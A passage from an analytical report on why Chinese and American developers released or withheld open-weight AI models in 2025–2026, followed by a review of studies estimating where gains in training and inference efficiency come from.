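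Moonshot also turned to open release. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, and that laggards might do so "to stir things up" (quoted in Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*). In July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.

| Developer | Model | Release in 2025 | Licence |
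|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April | Apache 2.0 |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | 30 June | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 11 July | modified MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July | MIT |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | 5 August | Apache 2.0 |

MiniMax also published a reasoning model in June. By December, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). One was Meituan, best known for food delivery. Licences also became looser. Alibaba had restricted the largest Qwen2.5 model in 2024 but released Qwen3 under a standard open-source licence.

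OpenAI's gpt-oss was a pair of reasoning models, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Days after R1 appeared, chief executive Sam Altman had written on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. But OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, which launched two days after gpt-oss, was closed.

### Why release suited the start-ups

A Chinese start-up that published its model's weights let foreigners who had never heard of it test the model on their own machines, so it did not have to persuade them to send their data to a server in China. Publishing the weights overcame only part of the distrust. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own hardware. The weights cannot send anything back to their creators, but Willison (2025) points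 out that because the training data is secret, a buyer cannot rule out that the model will insert security holes into the code it writes.

Open release also brought customers. Yang said in August 2025 that it did not help Moonshot improve its base model, but that a start-up could, for example, build a legal assistant on K2. He called the decision to release openly a mixture of belief and market strategy.

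Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups that open release could help them attract investors and staff. These start-ups needed investment. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

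Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips leads Chinese companies to publish their weights. Webster counts it among the motives, since US export controls make it hard for Chinese start-ups to both train models and serve users. A start-up that publishes its weights can let other companies serve the users and keep its own chips for training. Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They cite idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies, and they argue that if scarcity were the cause, companies with few chips would publish their models and companies with many would keep theirs closed. Yet Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud, publishes more than anyone.

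Alibaba is weaker evidence than it seems against the scarcity explanation. It kept its most powerful models closed until August 2026, as we would expect of a company with plenty of chips if scarcity encourages open release. Webster attributes this partly to Alibaba's ability to serve users itself. Idle machines in someone else's data centre are also of limited use to a start-up that has to pay for them. But Z.ai has no large cloud of its own and still launched a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, in spring 2026. A shortage of chips probably made open release more attractive to start-ups, but it did not force them into it.

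### Five explanations for Chinese openness

Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, offer five reasons why Chinese companies as a group give models away. They say that training is cheap in China, open models bring prestige, they undercut American companies' prices, the Chinese state can absorb the cost, and free models create demand for Chinese cloud services and hardware. They conclude that a strategy with so many independent motives should last. That holds only if these motives influence the companies that decide whether to release models, and the evidence for this is uneven.

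The argument that free models increase sales of a company's other products is best supported for cloud computing, at least at Alibaba. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source helps the company by increasing demand for AI, and therefore for computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth to developers who build on free Qwen models, but the total does not separate those customers from the rest. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so this motive cannot explain their releases. The wider version of the argument, in which free models lead other countries to buy Chinese solar panels and power equipment, is pure inference, since no AI company is known to have released a model for that reason.

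The founders' statements directly support prestige as a motive. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise found that researchers at these companies see release as a way to gain credibility abroad. National prestige does not explain why DeepSeek started, since the company appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Beijing may, however, have tolerated and encouraged open release because it made China look good.

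Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". This is a simpler explanation than a deliberate attack on American prices. Open release does limit what OpenAI can charge, but a start-up that gives its model away loses its own sales, while lower American prices help all of OpenAI's competitors, including those that released nothing. Few start-ups would give up sales just to lower American prices.

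Low training costs make releasing a model affordable, but they don't explain why a company would release it. Kotasthane and colleagues cite $294,000 for R1, which excludes the $5.6 million run for V3, and elsewhere put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million. Whatever the amount, the company has already spent it when it decides whether to release the model.

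State money is the weakest of the five. China has invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2014, and provinces offer vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model. But money for chip factories does not fund model developers. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the government has mostly created favourable conditions instead of subsidising open-weight developers directly, although state bodies have invested in Z.ai. ChinaTalk goes further, saying that money to support open-source development never materialised.

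The best-supported motives are therefore commercial interest and the wish for professional respect. A company can drop a commercial strategy that stops making money, so openness based on these motives may be less durable than Kotasthane and colleagues suggest.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta lost its lead among open developers just as Chinese companies were copying its strategy. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also entered an unreleased version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. That version took second place, while the one people could download ranked about thirtieth. By December, Meinhardt and colleagues' list of the 25 highest-rated open models on the site included no Meta models.

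Meta had also announced Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with about two trillion parameters, but kept postponing its release. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that senior members of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model. Later that month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

Meta released Muse Spark, Llama's closed successor, on 8 April 2026. It put the model into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp but published neither the weights nor a technical paper. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Meta's departure might have badly weakened the field a year earlier, but by April 2026 five other major developers of open models were well established. If so, Meta's openness had also become less valuable to Meta, since developers could easily find a substitute for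 Llama.

Four months later Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a long essay warning against concentrating control of advanced AI in a few companies or governments. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. He cited competition with China as part of his case and called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

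Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. But three days earlier, Meta had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose about 4% on the afternoon of that launch.

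In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) places Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released one to three months earlier. The licence requires a separate agreement from any company that uses the model in its products and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business. This threshold covers many mid-sized companies, whereas Llama 2's threshold of 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of very large ones.

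Meta now releases a good model openly and keeps its best ones closed, much as Mistral did in 2024 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta loses little by releasing its models. That still holds for Muse Spark Open, which has stronger open rivals, but not for Muse Wonder, which competes with the best models from Google and OpenAI.

### Chinese companies close some of their models

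Alibaba had already been dividing its models in a similar way. It had kept its earlier "Max" models closed, and in September 2025 it did the same with Qwen3-Max, its first model with a trillion parameters. In spring 2026 it also kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed, although the previous version of that model, which processes text, audio, images and video, had been open. According to Digital Today, Alibaba Cloud pointed out that developers had downloaded the Omni series relatively little. Alibaba continued to publish smaller models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists Qwen3.6 versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters as open, while Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max were closed.

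Tencent also sold access to its flagship Hunyuan models without releasing them, and Baidu kept Ernie 5.0 closed, despite its well-publicised open release of Ernie 4.5. ChinaTalk attributes the shift to the need for revenue, because smaller open models help a company find customers overseas but do not pay for a large data centre.

The change did not last at Alibaba, which published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, after Moonshot's success with Kimi K3. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba also followed Moonshot in asking for a share of revenue from companies that sell access to the model.

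### When release becomes the price of entry

Suppose a software developer has time to test three new models a month from little-known companies and considers only open ones. If three strong models come out that month, the developer tests them all, but if twelve equally strong ones come out, each has a one-in-four chance of being tested. Releasing weights still helps a newcomer, because a closed model would not be tested at all, but it brings a quarter of the attention it once did. A company may then publish its weights mainly to avoid being ignored.

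By the end of 2025 the best open models were about equally good. The top fourteen in Meinhardt and colleagues' list came from six developers, and only 26 points on Chatbot Arena's scale separated the first from the fourteenth. With a gap that size, voters prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time.

Adoption was much less equal. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Qwen dominated, with some contribution from DeepSeek, and that adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot was "quite limited". Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that many developers make open models, while about four substantial providers offer closed ones. He writes that a typical open model is less likely each month to be tried even once. Many users also set up an open model once and never replace it, which protects Qwen and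 puts late entrants at a greater disadvantage. He expected small and mid-sized developers to move into niches or change their business plans.

Download counts suggest the same, though they are a poor measure of attention. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) relays a finding that 1.5% of the site's repositories received 99.2% of downloads, and that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. But models with under a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, so these figures are weak evidence about competition between flagship models a thousand times larger. Volunteers also republish compressed copies of popular models, and downloads of these copies do not count towards the original company's total.

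Financial markets no longer reacted to new models as they had to R1. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2 that ranked second among open models on Chatbot Arena. Interconnect's *kimi kimi on the wall* notes that shares of Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, fell at the time because of disappointing shopping sales. Competition among models explains only part of the muted reaction, because a second surprise of the same kind would have had less effect even without competitors.

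The rewards for Chinese companies as a group grew quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models went from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. The number of serious Chinese developers grew by much less than this 25-fold increase in share, so the average developer gained users despite the added competition, though most of the gain went to a few of them.

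A newcomer could still become well known. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* calls Kimi K2's release another such moment, and by November Lambert thought that Moonshot's Kimi was becoming a household name alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. Tunguz, an investor, found that the leading open model on OpenRouter changed repeatedly as MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Tencent launched new ones. Kimi K3 drew even more attention in 2026. These exceptions suggest that a company can still earn a reputation, at least for a while, by releasing a model that is clearly better than the other free ones.

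The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss came 24th in Meinhardt and colleagues' list, behind 22 Chinese models, yet Interconnects singles out its strong adoption. The mismatch is partly because Chatbot Arena voters undervalued the model, which had the fourth-highest score of the 25 on an index of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It was also small enough to run cheaply and came from a famous company.

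Its origin probably mattered too. Lambert finds that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. A business that would not use Chinese models had little else to choose from in late 2025, since Mistral's was the only other non-Chinese model among the 25. Muse Spark Open has the same advantage over Kimi K3, although Lambert warns that Meta's complicated licence could limit its adoption.

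## November 2025 to February 2026: studies of where efficiency gains come from

Between November 2025 and February 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published three studies that help determine whether a company's efficiency depends on having more chips than anyone else or on a few tricks that anyone can copy. A company that relies on such tricks gives away a lot by publishing its training methods, while one that relies on having more chips gives away little.

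These studies followed a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and eight co-authors, who analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. They worked out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and credited the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists estimate productivity growth in the same way. This approach gives a single total and does not identify the inventions that contributed to it.

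### Testing inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six co-authors tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by measuring individual inventions. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped one component at a time for an older version and calculated how much more efficient the newer version was at a fixed prediction error.

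| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block | keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size | 1.87 (over RMSNorm after each block) |
| AdamW | turns gradients into parameter changes | 1.67 (over SGD, a simpler optimiser) |
| Rotary encoding | tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | transforms each token's representation within a layer | 1.17 |
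| Cosine schedule | shrinks the training steps over time | under 1.05 |

The team then compared two whole designs, a modern transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier text, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, predicts that the modern design is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. In a narrower test, the team put four old components back into the transformer at once. Based on the single tests, this should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it did so by a factor of only 1.33.

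Gundlach and his co-authors suspect that the components of a design work best together, so an older component performs worse in a modern network than it did alongside components from its own period. If so, a rival that copies one component into a different design should expect a smaller gain than tests of single components suggest. Moonshot had a similar problem when it combined Muon with DeepSeek's attention design, and had to develop a fix. A complete recipe, such as the one in DeepSeek's report on V3, is therefore more useful to a competitor than a list of individual techniques.

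The team took estimates from other papers for inventions it did not test: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team's explanation for most of the shortfall is that its test models were tiny, and some inventions help more as compute grows. To check this, it trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type. No model can predict text perfectly, so the error has a floor, which the team put at 1.9. Above that floor, the error with training compute C was

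LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)  transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

The transformer's error falls faster because its exponent is larger. To see what this does to the efficiency gain, write the old method's error above the floor as aC^(−α) and the new method's as bC^(−β). Let f(C) be the gain, so that the new method with compute C / f(C) does as well as the old one with C:

b(C / f(C))^(−β) = aC^(−α).

Solving for the gain gives

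f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, as the usual formula for effective compute assumes. The gain grows with compute if β is greater than α and shrinks if β is smaller, as Moonshot's own curves suggested for Muon.

For the LSTM and the transformer, 1 − α/β is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

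| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The gain rises almost fiftyfold from the first row to the last without any new invention. It also depends on which model's compute is the starting point. By the same curves, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, a gain of more than 3,000-fold.

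The team found one other change whose value grows with compute, a correction to how developers split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla pointed to a more even split, with 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. A developer who follows the older rule gets further from the right balance with every increase in compute, so switching to the newer rule helps more at larger scales.

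At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives an efficiency gain of a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and all the improvements that do not depend on scale 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360. On a log scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could reflect better data, inventions the team missed or errors in its curves.

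These results make any annual rate of efficiency progress hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but more compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer if the gain over that transformer is a fixed twofold, as the team assumes.

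### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The weak point is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The team trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the total of 3,360 applies to a budget about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI describes this as "heroically extrapolating" and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The team's own checks show that the total depends heavily on the extrapolation. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curve fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The team halved its central estimate, from 6,930, when it revised the paper in November 2026. The paper may also underestimate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.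 The conclusion that two changes outweigh all the rest is more robust than the total, since it held in every variation the team tried.

The true share of scale-dependent gains could be higher than 88%. The exponents for the older and newer transformers are 0.089 and 0.093, which the team treats as practically equal. If the small difference is real, the gain from the "scale-independent" improvements would also grow, by a factor of 1.8 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The fixed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts also looks low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain keeps growing with compute.

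Everything in the reconstruction dates from 2023 or earlier, so it leaves out multi-head latent attention, Muon and reinforcement learning for reasoning, the methods DeepSeek and Moonshot are best known for. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models improved on tests such as GPQA by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends on scale too, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, but it knows of no experiment that settles this.

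### What a steeper curve does to a follower

Suppose again that laboratory A has ten times as much compute as laboratory B. If both train LSTMs, B's error above the floor is 1.17 (10^0.067) times A's. If both switch to transformers, it is 1.24 (10^0.093) times A's. The new method therefore widens A's lead in quality, even though B has copied it perfectly. B's lag in months stays the same, because B still matches A's current model once its own compute has grown tenfold.

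*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that large developers have gained much more from new methods than small ones. A developer that had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from them over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought. This example fits a university group better than DeepSeek, which used 250 times the team's 2023 compute budget for V3.

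Large developers may have a more lasting advantage in finding such methods. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM beats the transformer below about 10¹³ FLOP, so a researcher who could run only smaller tests would have rejected the transformer. A future method might outperform existing ones only above 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that runs its tests at 10²³ FLOP would see no reason to use it, and would struggle to confirm a rumour that it worked.

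This advantage would hold only against poorer rivals. Forethought points out that scale-dependent gains become easier to notice as compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin in 2026, so researchers would have stumbled on the transformer by now if nobody had invented it in 2017. Similarly, if OpenAI had a secret method that worked only at very large scale, Google and Anthropic would probably find it too, because they run experiments of similar size.

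*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the field may have found so many methods that favour large scale because it was scaling up at the time. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Such methods would help a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough chips, and would be less useful to the leading laboratories. This is still a conjecture.

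### Better text instead of better networks

Training data is another candidate for the missing factor. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better training text, although new designs such as the Muon optimizer and DeepSeek's attention had recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because prediction error on one body of text is a poor measure of a model trained on another. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, their largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0. Switching from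 the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model, improved it by a factor of 3.7.

The two factors multiply to 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only 15-fold over six years. The components of the transformer also had a smaller joint gain than their separate gains implied.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for large models. They argue that developers have to choose text carefully for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small compute budgets and hurts at large ones. Such a gain favours laboratories with little compute, but V3 took 330,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs,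 and the benefit may disappear at that scale.

Patel and Han's experiment used only public datasets. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, according to Epoch AI. Published weights do not include the training data, so a developer can release a model's weights and still keep an advantage from its private data. A rival can recover part of that advantage only by distilling the finished model.

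### Compute and company know-how in 809 models

The second FutureTech study looks for differences between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = k + 0.79 log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε,

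where y is the score after a correction for guessing, c is training compute and k is a constant. The term δ captures what all developers gained between one period and the next, ν captures what is special about the company, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%.

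A company effect of ν raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/0.79) would. DeepSeek's ν is 0.28, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.28/0.79), or 2.3.

#### Mostly compute at the top

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. The top model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the top model of their last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which took away 1.3.

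OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. The study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute contributes 2.2 under the same equation, still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without any models whose compute estimates came from that source and reached the same conclusion.

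Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The study's regression table implies that the factor had already reached 7.8 in the period in between, so all of the measured gain had come by then. The margins of error leave room for some further progress, but the figures look more like a single step than a constant annual rate.

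#### Company factors

Mertens and colleagues measure each company's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. The ranges below are based on the standard errors in their regression but leave out any uncertainty about the effect of compute.

| Company | Factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
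| Meta | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

DeepSeek's low figure is surprising, since V3 matched Meta's largest Llama with about a twelfth of the compute. This is partly because the range for DeepSeek includes 1, so the study cannot distinguish it from the small developers. The figure also depends on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major companies, and the same conversion makes DeepSeek about seven times as efficient as Meta, level with Google, and about a quarter as efficient as OpenAI. Those figures fit the history of V3 much better, but they rest on few models and on guesses about OpenAI's compute.

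Microsoft's figure probably reflects its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text. As with distilled models, the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the models that generated the text.

The comparison group probably also makes companies that publish their weights look less exceptional than they are. Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, where 770 entries build on 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tuned Qwen inherited Alibaba's efficiency along with the weights, so open release has passed on some of the know-how that the study is meant to measure.

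#### Whether the know-how lasts

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute. They think company know-how can matter more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and company effects contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. They infer that methods spread more slowly than people often assume, and that some companies can earn extra profits from what they know.

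That inference goes further than the evidence. The regression gives each company one factor for the whole period, because there were too few models to estimate how it changed over time. A company whose secret leaked after six months could therefore have the same factor as one that kept its secret throughout. The variation within companies also calls for caution. After adjusting for compute and date, a company's model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so companies do not reliably repeat their own successes.

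The study also relies on a single test and leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues used a mathematics test instead, the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the estimated spread between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. When they added ten reasoning models, including o1, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

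### The price of running a model

Training happens once, but a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the cost of inference has fallen. For dates between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token any provider charged. This accounts for the long answers of reasoning models, which the price per token alone does not. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

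| Yearly fall in price for a given score | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price is therefore better evidence of technical progress than a fall in OpenAI's prices, which may only reflect a smaller profit margin. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year. After adjusting for this, the fall in open-weight prices implies a gain of about threefold a year from better models and software, though the 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 1.4 to 8 times.

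The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, slightly less than hardware improvements alone would explain. Efficient open-weight models appeared, but the typical new release was no cheaper for its quality.

A developer that publishes a model is unlikely to keep this kind of gain. If an architecture needs less memory, every company that hosts the model saves the same amount, and competition forces hosts to pass the saving on to customers. The owner of a closed model can keep the saving as profit until a rival offers something equally good. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts that limit at a year or less, based on the lag between frontier models and the best open models that run on a single consumer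 graphics card. It concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

The cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and wrote longer answers. In November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight, while closed models made the fewest errors. Closed companies were spending their savings on better answers, much as Amodei had predicted they would do with savings in training.

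### Rates and their ranges

Estimates of annual progress disagree partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, provides another estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | training, rebuilt from known inventions | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
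| Patel and Han | small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | training, judged by many tests | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running open-weight models | 3 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, early 2026 | all training, including reasoning | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The range in the second row comes from the 25% change in the exponents described above, and the narrow range in the third row covers only random variation. The two lowest figures come from experiments and count only the inventions the researchers chose to test. The higher figures come from comparing released models and include everything developers did, published or not.

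Comparisons of released models have their own bias, because the companies with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Epoch AI cites the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate in the 2024 estimate by up to a factor of nine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test whether they vary.

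Epoch AI finds its own best guess, tenfold progress a year, hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks do not look that different. A more direct comparison, between GPT-3 and the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both play a large part. It leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

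This uncertainty also affects estimates of how far a follower should trail the leader. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would trail by 12 months if efficiency doubles each year, and by 5 months if it grows fiftyfold. An observed lag of four months is therefore close to what compute alone would predict if efficiency grows fiftyfold a year. If efficiency only doubles, the lag is a third of the prediction, and the follower is doing much better than its compute would suggest.

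It is unclear how long any of these rates can last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes that researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate pages from training text and correcting the balance between model size and data. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research to date multiplies efficiency by about 2.1 (range 1.4 to 5.7). If a laboratory's research staff stays the same size, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Steady exponential progress therefore requires growing research effort, either from more people or from AI systems that do part of the work. A laboratory short of chips has less room to expand its use of AI systems.

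## April to July 2026: a muted response to DeepSeek V4, a strong one to Kimi K3

DeepSeek and Moonshot both published their models' weights and long accounts of their methods, but only Moonshot's release drew a strong response. On Friday 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1. The following Monday, stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan rose to record highs. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within two days shares in its Chinese rival Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu AI, had fallen 35%. By 20 July Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

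### How V4 handles a million tokens

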